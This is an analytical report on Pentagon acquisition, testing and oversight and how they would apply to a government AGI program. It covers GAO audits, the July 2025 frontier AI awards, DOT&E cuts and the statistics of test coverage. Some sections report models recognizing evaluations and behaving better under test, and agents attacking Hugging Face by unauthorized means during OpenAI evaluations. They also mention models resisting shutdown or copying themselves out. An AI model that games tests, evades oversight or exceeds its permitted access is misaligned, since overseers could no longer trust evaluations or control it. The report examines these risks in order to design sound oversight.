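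Some Pentagon buyers were surprised by the cost of software and AI. One company proposed charging the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software in a new combat vehicle, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused. Officials on Linchpin, another Army project, said government buyers often count the cost of training a model but forget the computing infrastructure it needs afterward. A government that owned its AGI would avoid license fees but would have to pay for all the infrastructure. If a program underestimated that bill, it might cut work with no delivery date, such as alignment research, to cover the difference.

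The department also lacks a complete picture of its own AI work and staff. Civilian agencies publish inventories of the AI they use, but GAO had to choose its Pentagon cases from a classified list of over 200 activities. DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce* covers an earlier GAO review, which found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce. Since then, the department has cut about 78,000 civilian posts, a tenth of the total, without assessing the effect on workload or readiness, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026). In GAO's weapons assessment, most programs reported workforce problems, and most had not refilled the posts they lost.

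The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined Advana, the main data platform of the Pentagon's AI office. Auditors tested 20 security controls that they considered critical to the accuracy and completeness of incoming data, and looked at three of the connected systems in detail.

The office had connected 78 of 387 non-financial systems without first signing the required data-sharing agreements. One of the three systems the auditors examined closely had sent data for almost three years before it had an agreement. Twenty-six of 29 users with privileged access had received it without accurate and complete request forms. Officials said they had not thought the federal standard applied to every system, and also blamed staff shortages and turnover.

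The auditors found weak controls, but no stolen data or wrong decision resulting from them. Even so, privileged access is one of the main things a program would have to control to protect an AGI's weights. The office's response is also discouraging, because it did not agree to or fully address 10 of the 12 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that, in response to the finding on missing agreements, the office said it planned to rely less on such agreements over the next two years.

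An earlier review, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024), found that the office's founding directive, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. Evaluators interviewed officials and read drafts and meeting records. The delay left other parts of the department unsure what the office was responsible for. The evaluators had also planned to study the office's AI purchases, but they dropped that half to concentrate on the overdue policies. The inspector general completed an evaluation of Maven in February 2026, but the report is classified, according to a later notice (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The public therefore knows less about how well the AI office buys AI than the number of audits might suggest.

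### Ways around the slow path

The Pentagon has several ways to avoid a 12-year program. One is the other transaction agreement, which lets officials and a company negotiate most of their own terms. Congress allows the department to use these agreements for research, prototypes and production that follows a prototype. The company can keep its normal accounting system and bargain over who owns the software and data. If officials chose the company competitively and the prototype works, they can usually move to production without another competition.

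This flexibility can attract firms that would otherwise avoid government work, including frontier AI companies. But these agreements don't automatically include the protections in an ordinary contract, so the government gets only the protections its negotiators ask for. GAO has warned that the agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. The shortage of experts matters more here than in ordinary contracting, where standard clauses can compensate for a buyer's inexperience.

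The software acquisition pathway, which the department set up in 2020, replaces long requirements documents with short ones and with written agreements between developers and users. Programs on the pathway are normally expected to deliver a first usable version within a year of first spending money. In March 2025 Hegseth made it the preferred route for developing software in weapon systems. Its results are hard to compare with those of other programs because GAO's annual assessment leaves out programs that use it. Two programs moved to the pathway during the latest review and dropped out of the sample.

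GAO has much better evidence on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast path for prototypes and early fielding that should take no more than five years. The department plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 largest programs on this path. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO tracked entered it with immature technology. Eight of those are still on the path, and seven still have immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technology, went into full-rate production within five years. The XM30 combat vehicle program took seven years just to identify its critical technologies. An Army program for augmented-reality headsets had no operational capability after three attempts in eight years, according to GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026). A fast path can therefore reduce paperwork without speeding up invention, which would be most of the work in an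 AGI program.

In 2025 the administration and Congress tried to speed up the whole acquisition system. An executive order in April directed the department to simplify its rules. Hegseth's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* followed in November, and the annual defense act in December. The reforms favor commercial products and would let officials manage related programs as a group. They also call for test plans to be adjusted to each program's size and type.

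Few results of the reforms are available so far. The average expected time to deliver a major weapon rose slightly in the first assessment after the reforms, from almost 12 years to just over 12. This is weak evidence about whether the reforms work, because most of those programs began long before 2025. GAO has noted, however, that the department struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same purpose.

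The new law also requires the acquisition system to put the needs of end users first. This is a sensible correction for most software, since ignoring users hurt OCX. But in an AGI program it would strengthen mission pressure by giving commanders a stronger claim on the developers' time.

### The July 2025 awards

The Pentagon's best-known agreements with frontier AI companies are with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its AI office, then still called the CDAO, announced them on 14 July 2025 (CDAO 2025). GAO identifies them as other transaction agreements, and the department may spend up to $200 million under each. The four companies could therefore receive up to $800 million in total, but they were not guaranteed that much. The office issued the awards under its own acquisition authority, which it presented as proof that the department could buy at the speed of new technology.

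The department was buying help in building "agentic AI workflows", in which AI agents carry out a series of tasks with limited human direction, for uses including combat, intelligence and office work. The announcement praised the companies' efforts to address AI's risks but listed no alignment or safety research among the department's purchases. It also gave officials no part in training the underlying models. The companies still chose the training data and alignment methods and decided when a model was ready, and each kept its model weights unless it agreed otherwise.

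These awards therefore fail both parts of the test for a government-led project. The government could not stop a training run, and it did not acquire a model to use as it saw fit. It also had little financial influence, because a company could lose its whole award and carry on training. Companies invested over $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to the Stanford figures in GAO's report, and the awards' combined ceiling is about a third of one percent of that.

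An other transaction agreement could give officials the right to halt training and take a copy of the weights. It could also reserve computing power for alignment research and let officials withhold payment until outside researchers had examined the model. But to get such terms, the department would need to offer far more money and have negotiators who knew what to ask for. Its later disputes with companies over limits on use suggest that putting off important terms is risky.

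### Would slow acquisition cripple an AGI program?

Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, and that an agency buying at that speed is no longer buying innovation. If an AGI program had to follow all six steps and wait two years for each new contract, it would probably fall behind companies that can change their plans in a week.

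But few supporters of an AGI program would put it through the normal process. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, for example, asked for special contracting powers, and the 2025 awards show that the department can already sign agreements with frontier companies outside the usual rules. Audits of past purchases are much less useful for judging a program with the president's backing, reliable money and exemptions written for it, because almost nothing in GAO's samples resembles one. The missile defense program had such exemptions, and it fielded interceptors quickly but then spent years repairing them.

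Congress could exempt an AGI program from contracting rules more easily than it could fix a shortage of knowledgeable staff. GAO found this shortage at every agency it asked. Even with an exemption, the program would need officials who can recognize a poor proposal, question a company's safety claims or decide that a training run should stop. A rushed program would have less time to recruit these officials and would give them bigger decisions. The audits therefore support the narrower worry that the Pentagon could start an AGI program quickly but supervise it badly.

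### Would the reviews act as a brake?

Some people hope the Pentagon's many reviews would slow an AGI program enough to make it safer. Whether they would depends on what the reviewers look for.

| Review | Main question | Chance of finding a hidden fault in a model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement approval | Do the armed forces need this? | None |
| Independent cost estimate | What will it cost? | None |
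| Milestone review | Is the program ready for its next phase? | Low, unless someone has already reported the fault |
| Technology readiness assessment | Do the key technologies work in realistic conditions? | Low, since a faulty model may perform well |
| System safety analysis | What could injure people or damage equipment? | Some, if engineers know to list the fault as a hazard |
| Legal review of weapons | Is the weapon lawful? | Low |
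| Cybersecurity testing | Can an attacker get in or disrupt a mission? | Low, though testers may find weak containment |
| Operational testing | Does the system work for its users? | Some, if the fault shows up in use |

Only the last four reviews deal mainly with what the system might do or what might happen to it. The others protect the budget and schedule, so a dangerous model that arrived on time could pass them. In GAO's latest assessment, the department had canceled or was considering canceling three programs, including OCX, because of long delays and development problems they could not overcome. Such a process can eventually stop a program that does not work, but it could miss the worst case for AGI, which is a program that works extremely well and has a fault nobody has noticed.

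The reviews also come late. Most of them control entry into production or use, but an AI system can do harm earlier, during training and testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A useful review would have to be able to stop the program before a large training run and again before anyone inside it gave the model access to other computers. The closest provision in current law is section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which requires a framework for assessing AI models. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) describes the framework as covering development, testing and deployment. But the framework excludes research systems, so it might not apply to an AGI until after the most dangerous stage.

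Delay by itself does not give safety researchers more time. GAO found eight programs that had postponed steps such as operational testing or production reviews in the past year while officially keeping their delivery dates or changing them much less. Time lost early in those programs left less time at the end, when testers do most of their work. If an AGI program spent an extra year on contracts but still had a presidential deadline, it would have less time for alignment.

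A slow process can still help, because it creates written records that Congress and auditors can read and gives officials several formal occasions to raise doubts. A program on a fast path loses some of these benefits. By law, a middle-tier program does not count as a major defense acquisition program, whatever it costs, so oversight written for major programs does not automatically apply. Staff in the operational test office told GAO (2026) that the services could use the middle-tier path to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee these programs.

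Congress gave the Pentagon's test office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to extend its oversight of middle-tier programs, but few were on its oversight list by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By then Hegseth had cut nearly 100 of the office's civilian posts, and GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

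Officials can also remove some reviews more easily than others. Federal law requires independent cost estimates and operational testing for the largest programs, but system safety analysis is required mainly by department policy, which the "barrier removal SWAT team" can waive. A rushed AGI program might therefore keep its cost estimate but lose its hazard analysis. Congress could instead exempt the program from requirement approval and the usual budget rules, but require by law an independent hazard review before each major training run.

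## How the Pentagon tests systems, and what would carry over to AGI

An independent hazard review would need evidence, most of it from tests. The Pentagon has tested weapons for decades under laws that limit how far developers can judge their own work. An AGI program in the department might follow the same practice, or its managers might avoid it by calling the work research.

### Developmental and operational testing

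Developmental testing is done by the program office and its contractors while engineers are still designing a system, to find faults and check the design against its specifications. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use the system on realistic missions against people playing the enemy. A radio could meet every specification and still fail an operational test because soldiers wearing gloves cannot work its buttons. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that operational testing is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat.

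The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the later tests of major systems. It separately judges whether a unit can complete its missions with the system, whether the system is reliable and usable enough for service, and whether it can survive an attack. It also oversees live-fire testing, in which testers fire real munitions at a vehicle or aircraft to learn what would happen to it and its crew.

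### Why Congress made the testers independent

Congress created the office in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross trace the decision to the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, a radar-guided antiaircraft gun that had failed tests (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Before 1983, the armed services had largely judged their own weapons. The new director would report to the defense secretary and Congress rather than to the officials who buy weapons.

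The Sergeant York was the office's first major case. In 1985 Army crews used the gun to defend ground forces against aircraft in simulated combat. Jack Krings, the first director, reported that it did not protect them adequately and was out of order too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the gun that August, after the department had spent about $1.8 billion on it. A year later Congress gave the office responsibility for live-fire testing, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armored vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

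The main legal requirement, section 4171 of title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*), bars a major weapon program from going beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until initial operational testing is complete. Contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and computer simulations or document reviews don't count as operational testing on their own, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4171*.

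The law requires a program to finish the test but doesn't require the weapon to pass. A secretary who dislikes the results can still order full production. The office's power comes from approving test plans and reporting the results to Congress, which makes a bad result harder to ignore.

Those results are often bad. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found only 4 of 11 systems fully effective in operation and 3 of 13 fully suitable for service. Over the previous nine years, the figures were 53 percent and 48 percent. The 2025 samples are too small to show that weapons are getting worse, but over the longer period about half of the systems fell short in realistic trials after their developers had thought them ready. Common problems included immature software and poor reliability. Managers of an AGI program could be just as overconfident, and they would have less experience with similar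 systems to check their judgment against.

### The rules for AI

The department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must show through realistic tests that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must also approve most of these weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

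An AGI program could copy the double approval, because the first decision comes before the system exists. But the directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover a general-purpose model, even one that could break into computer networks.

The department's AI ethics principles, which Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted in February 2020, apply more widely. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A governable system is one that people can switch off if it shows unintended behavior, which is close to one aim of alignment work. A reliable system must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergo testing within them. AGI fits that principle poorly because it is meant to do nearly everything.

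*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hegseth described responsible AI differently, as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely". Truthfulness and security are both worth testing for, but a model could give accurate answers on a well-guarded network and still resist an order to shut down.

Testers have more detailed guidance in a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which the department published in December 2024. In its annual report, the test office calls for significant, sustained investment in facilities that could imitate enemy AI and other new threats, so the test equipment lags behind the guidance. Section 218 of the fiscal 2026 defense act creates an alternative test path for new software programs to "enhance agility", as Kraus notes. A shorter path could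 help AGI testers if it let them examine each new version quickly, but it would hurt if managers used it to skip the slow tests that look for rare faults.

### Section 1533

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the newest law on testing military AI, orders the defense secretary to set up a cross-functional team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, test procedures, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also decide how thoroughly to assess a model based on the risks of its intended use. Systems still in research are exempt.

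| Deadline | Required step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organizations that will lead on each kind of AI application |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | End the team and pass its duties to a successor |

It is unclear whether the department met the June 2026 deadline. It has to brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, but it doesn't have to publish the briefings.

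ARI, an advocacy group that helped keep the provision in the final act, says it puts oversight of military AI on "a durable institutional footing". Kraus thinks the department might carry out the provision with less concern for safety than the text suggests, because the department's own AI strategy accepts more risk. The team's membership supports his doubt. The head of the AI office leads the team, and the law names information officers, AI officers and acquisition executives as members, but not the operational test office. Unless the secretary adds that office, the people who want to field AI would write the standards for judging it.

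The definition of a major AI system leaves another gap. To qualify, the AI must affect an important information system, support the department's work, and have at least 500 users a year. A secret AGI with 200 users could therefore be in full operation without requiring an assessment. User count is a reasonable sign of importance for office software, but a few people with a very capable model could do a great deal of damage.

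### The cut of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also ended contractor support within seven days and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. The order reduced the staff by about 74 percent and the budget by nearly 80 percent, according to Defense News.

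Counts of the earlier staff differ. Breaking Defense reported 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 military personnel at the time of the order. A GAO breakdown shows 89 civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the office had regained some of its staff by then.

The office's cyber assessment program fell from ten positions to five in the cut, then recovered to nine. That is encouraging for AI, since cyber testers already attack software as part of their job. However, Military Times reported that the office had closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, the most natural place for work on unfamiliar AI.

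Former senior defense officials thought the cut might speed up fielding but would remove independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Senator Jack Reed called it "reckless and damaging". The remaining staff told GAO they now handled more programs, including some outside their expertise. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the department had stopped the contract with the company that held it.

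The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because of the staff cut and partly because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. It identified no weapon that had reached troops with a fault the old staff would have caught, though such a case might take years to appear. The annual report rated 62 percent of the year's tests as fully adequate, about the same as in earlier years, but the cut came in the last third of that fiscal year.

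Congress responded in section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Warren and Norcross argue that the department is not complying. By May 2026 the department had also missed a deadline to tell the defense committees how the cuts had affected testing. The office's study of its own staff and workload was still under way in June.

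Amy Henninger became director of DOT&E on 23 March 2026, according to the office's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025) reported that she promised at her confirmation hearing to press for automation wherever possible, though not at the expense of live testing. Automation would help a small staff run more tests, but it would help less with deciding what to test for, which is the harder part of judging a new kind of AI.

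In late July 2026 the department removed the links to 25 years of the office's annual reports. It said that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of US weaknesses, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. POGO found that the reports were still on the site on 17 August for anyone who knew the address, and reposted them. By the end of the month, reading them on the site required a Defense Department access card, according to Defense News. The law still requires an unclassified version for Congress.

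The department's argument has some merit, and it would have more for AGI, because a published description of how testers defeated a model's safeguards could help others do the same. But testers could publish their conclusions without describing the method. Withholding whole reports also conceals what the department knew when it decided to field a system.

### How well operational testing fits AGI

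Pentagon testers begin with a stated requirement, and an AGI program would have trouble writing one. Its most important requirement would be that the system not act against its legitimate overseers, and no list of successful missions can show that the system meets that requirement.

The test office also needs to know the setting in which a system will be used. It reviews whether a test plan covers the environments and threats that troops expect to face, and in 2025 it criticized some plans for leaving out arctic and tropical conditions. Unlike climates, the situations in which people might use a general-purpose model are too many to list, especially if the model can start tasks of its own.

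Testers need a finished system, or one that closely resembles the version troops will receive. Developers often change a model after release by training it further, giving it new tools or connecting it to other programs, and the original test results may not apply to the changed model. For example, a model that was safe when it could only write text may not be safe with access to a payroll system.

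Section 4171 also fits AGI poorly because it depends on production. Producing a ship or missile is slow and expensive, which gives Congress time to react. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so there may be no small first batch at which to stop. The section also covers only weapon systems, and a general-purpose model may not count as one. A law written for AGI would have to control training, access to outside networks and each major expansion in use.

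AGI is easier to test than a weapon in some respects. A chatbot receives text both in tests and in real use, so a test can match real use almost exactly, whereas no test range can reproduce a war. Testers can run thousands of copies at once and repeat an experiment from the same starting point. They can also examine the model's internal workings, although researchers understand only part of what they find.

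### How many tests would be enough

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses. If each test is an independent trial that resembles real use, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need so many trials that a model with exactly that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. That gives

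(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 30,000.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |

If the model fails once during the tests, the number needed to support the 1-in-10,000 claim rises to about 47,400.

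Weapons testers almost never have this much evidence. The missile defense system in Alaska made 19 intercept attempts in 20 years, and even 19 hits would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 15 percent. Engineers partly compensate by testing parts separately and using physics to predict how the whole system will behave, which AI researchers cannot yet do.

Software makes it practical to run 30,000 short trials, but longer tasks are harder to test at that scale. If each trial takes an agent a day, testers need to run 1,000 copies for a month. If a person has to spend an hour checking each result, the checking takes about 15 years of one person's working time, and a checker may miss a subtle failure.

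A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high. At that rate, about 4,000 of GenAI.mil's first 40 million prompts would have gone wrong. The department could tolerate 4,000 clumsy summaries, but it might not be able to tolerate a model copying itself to an outside computer even once.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so a large number of tests can be misleading if many of them are similar. Test writers often produce many versions of the same scenario, and a model that handles one will probably handle the others. Suppose they write 300 scenarios with 100 variants each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the total by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.5, or 50.5. The 30,000 tests then count as about 594 independent ones, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 200. This correction is rough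 for rare failures.

Failures in use may not be independent either. A fault in one artillery shell is weak evidence of a fault in a shell from another factory, but every copy of a model has the same weights. An average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk that thousands of copies will fail together in a situation nobody tested, such as a sudden loss of contact with headquarters during a war.

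### Models that recognize tests

The assumption that tests resemble real use fails in a more troubling way if the model can tell the two apart. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked frontier models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of ordinary use. The models did much better than chance, though the best still did worse than the human comparison group. Anthropic reported that year that one of its models sometimes said during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers weakened the internal signals connected with that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment.

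These findings do not show that models generally hide dangerous intentions, because a model can recognize a test and behave no differently. Even a model that does behave differently when tested need not be planning to deceive anyone. Training may have taught it to be more careful in situations that look like tests.

Even a large number of trials reveals little about a model that recognizes most or all tests and always behaves well in the ones it recognizes. If it recognizes 99 percent of them, only about 300 of 30,000 trials reveal anything about its behavior in real use, and a perfect score can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100. If it recognizes every test, no number of trials will help. The testers would probably not know which case they were in, because a safe model and a model that behaved well only during tests would get the same score.

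Pentagon testers have little experience with systems that behave differently when tested, because a tank cannot detect a test. Volkswagen's emissions scheme is a better precedent. The company's engineers wrote software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. US regulators exposed the scheme in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. The engineers had designed this deception, and investigators could eventually find it in the code. A language model might learn similar behavior during training without anyone intending it.

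Testers could do the AI equivalent of testing a car on ordinary roads by hiding their scenarios among real requests, replaying real tasks with small changes, or studying logs of actual use for behavior that never appeared in tests. GenAI.mil receives millions of genuine requests, which would give the department useful material for this. But the most important situations, such as an opportunity to disable oversight, are hard to copy realistically, and testers can't safely wait for real ones to occur.

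### Hazards during the test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, began while OpenAI was evaluating its agents. The attack suggests that testing is not always the cautious choice. To find out whether an agent can break into computers, evaluators have to give it tools, time and a reason to try. A more realistic environment produces more informative results and is harder for the model to recognize as a test, but it also makes an escape more harmful. Cutting every outside connection is safer, but it may let the model recognize that it is being tested.

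One incident cannot show how often tests go wrong, and this one happened at a company rather than in the Pentagon. But it does establish that the danger exists with systems well short of any agreed definition of AGI. It also shows that a model can cause trouble without goals of its own, since the agents were using unauthorized means to pursue the task people had given them.

Weapons testers have long faced a similar conflict between realism and safety. Their annual report lists safety restrictions, and networks that cyber testers were not allowed to attack, among the things that made tests less realistic. Missile ranges close areas where debris might fall, and range safety officers can destroy a missile that leaves its planned path even if the program manager wants to keep collecting data.

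An AGI program could give a similar officer control over the test network. The officer would need to be independent of the developers and the evaluators, because each group has a reason to let a test continue. Unlike a missile, which takes a predictable path, an AI agent might not look dangerous until it has already left the test network, so automatic limits on network access would be more important than a person watching a screen.

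### What would carry over

Independent testing would carry over best, because it does not depend on the technology. An AGI program's testers could have their own budget, choose their own tests and report to someone other than the official who promised the system. Congress is considering less independent testing for a related technology. A 2026 Senate bill, as PolicyRisk's *S4784* summarizes it, would make the commander of a proposed robotics command the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The command's staff would know the equipment well, but they would also want to use it.

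The test office's own plans show a similar tension. The office wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, partly so that developers learn about faults while they are cheap to fix. In December 2025 GAO also pressed for early testing, recommending that the services involve testers in acquisition strategies and test in repeated cycles. The department fully agreed with 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations, but Warren and Norcross say that it had carried out none by August 2026.

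Early involvement would be even more valuable for AGI, because some hazards arise before the model is finished. But testers who work beside developers for years may start to share their hopes and blind spots. One team could work with the developers throughout training, and a second team that had taken no part could make the final judgment. Having two teams would require more staff, and in January 2026 the operational test office had 45 civilian positions for its whole portfolio.

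Adversarial test teams would carry over with some retraining. The Pentagon's cyber red teams break into systems as an enemy would. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that section 1507 of the act bars the secretary from eliminating certain teams that support operational tests without first giving Congress a certification. These teams could test whether spies can steal the weights or trick the model. They would need alignment researchers to help them test whether the model itself might act against its operators.

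Testing under realistic conditions remains a good principle for AGI, but the tests would have to include events that military exercises usually leave out. Testers should see what the model does when an authorized person orders it to stop, when two legitimate commanders disagree, or when following the rules means failing the mission. Commanders would also learn from these exercises, since the same situations arise in war.

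Reports to Congress would also carry over. They would be most useful if the testers could send them without the program's approval, as the operational test director can. A report before each large training run might be more useful than an annual one, because the program could produce several new versions of the model in a year. Congress would need cleared staff who could understand the reports, and outside researchers would need unclassified versions to check the methods.

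### Whether AI companies have equivalents

Frontier companies have more experience than the Pentagon in testing large models. Their staff look for dangerous knowledge, deception and ways around safeguards, sometimes during training. Several companies publish long reports, often called system cards, when they release a model, and invite outside groups such as METR to test it. The reports of the Pentagon's operational test office can be read only with an access card, so the public can now learn more about the faults of a commercial chatbot than about those of some weapons.

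AI companies' testing is less independent than the Pentagon's. A company's evaluators usually report to executives who also decide the release date, and outside testers generally work on the company's terms and schedule. Executive Order 14409 requests early government access but does not make release depend on a test. No law like section 4171 stops a company from releasing a frontier model nationally before independent testers have finished.

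Companies can lose sales and reputation over faulty models, and outside researchers can probe their public models. These pressures work better for faults that users notice than for ones that appear only in rare situations. A classified AGI program would lack most of these pressures, so it would need independent testers more than a company does.

If a contractor ran the program for the Pentagon, company staff would probably still do most of the testing, because they would have the tools and know the model. Government testers could check a sample of that work, but they would also need the right to design secret tests, examine the model's internal workings and test it again after each major change. Unless the contract granted those rights, they might have to judge an AGI from the developer's own report, which would not count as an operational test of a weapon under section 4171.

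## How the Pentagon has dealt with frontier AI companies since 2025

The Pentagon and a frontier AI company have already fought, in public and in court, over who decides whether a model is fit for a military task. That fight and the surrounding strategy and deployments are the closest we have to direct evidence of mission pressure on frontier AI, though the Pentagon was a buyer, not an owner. Some of the same officials would oversee an AGI program if the department started one soon.

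### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a six-page memo, in which Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins." He wants seven Pace-Setting Projects to show everyone else how fast to work.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Pair elite units with technology innovators to find new ways of fighting with and against AI |
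| Agent Network | Combat | Develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Speed up simulations, to stay ahead of enemies who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed methods of deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
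| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give leading models to three million staff at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out how to build and deploy office agents quickly and securely |

One person leads each project and shows progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The first users had to demonstrate each project by 9 July 2026, six months after the memo. Every service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after. The AI office ranks these by speed and impact.

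In Strategic Computing, yearly demonstrations pushed research aside, and these leaders have to show progress every month. The schedule may do less damage here, because software is easier to demonstrate than a robot vehicle and frequent feedback from users can expose faults early. But none of the seven projects has testing or alignment as its main purpose, and a leader whose team spent a month investigating one rare failure would have little progress to show that month.

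In the memo, Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This may refer to AI alignment, but he did not define the term. AI researchers would take him to mean that the department should field models even if they do not reliably do what people intend. Managers, who often use the word for agreement among offices, would think he meant that projects should start before everyone has signed off.

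The managers' reading has some support. The rest of that paragraph is about adoption rates and cycle times, and Hegseth later tells the AI office to make sure that existing policy "aligns" with his orders. The sentence is therefore not proof that he knowingly accepted misaligned AI. Still, staff will read it in a memo about AI that orders no new safety tests to balance it.

His other instructions are clearer. The AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". Testers can run thousands of short trials in 30 days, but they probably can't also investigate a strange result, wait for the company to correct the model and test it again.

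The memo also makes officials justify slowing a project down. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to explain the refusal to Michael, but there is no similar deadline for a project leader who ignores a tester's warning. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board", apparently the formal version of the SWAT team, can waive requirements that are not set by statute.

Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, funding on these terms raises the reward for capability without raising the reward for alignment. Measuring mission impact could partly correct this if officials counted failures as well as successes.

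Hegseth's memo required that, by 8 July, every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Officials were already demanding this of one company, and the memo made it a rule for all of them. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memo is better evidence of what leaders want than of what their staff do. Hegseth had reasons for urgency, since normal acquisition is slow and people can die when a useful tool arrives late.

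### GenAI.mil and Maven in use

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. More than 1.3 million people in the department had used it by early May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). Stanley's later figure of up to 2 million users a week suggests use kept growing quickly.

A Pentagon official told the newspaper that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to write operations orders for Latin America in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. That is much faster if the claim is accurate, but the official did not say whether the orders were as good as before. An error in such an order is more serious than one in an office summary, though several officers would normally read the order before anyone acted on it.

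Maven is much closer to combat. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to bring machine learning into intelligence work, and later combined Palantir's Maven Smart System with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model. During the war in Iran, the combined system analyzed classified data from satellites and other surveillance and suggested hundreds of targets, with precise locations. The Washington Examiner attributes this account to the Washington Post, and the number of targets is not an official count.

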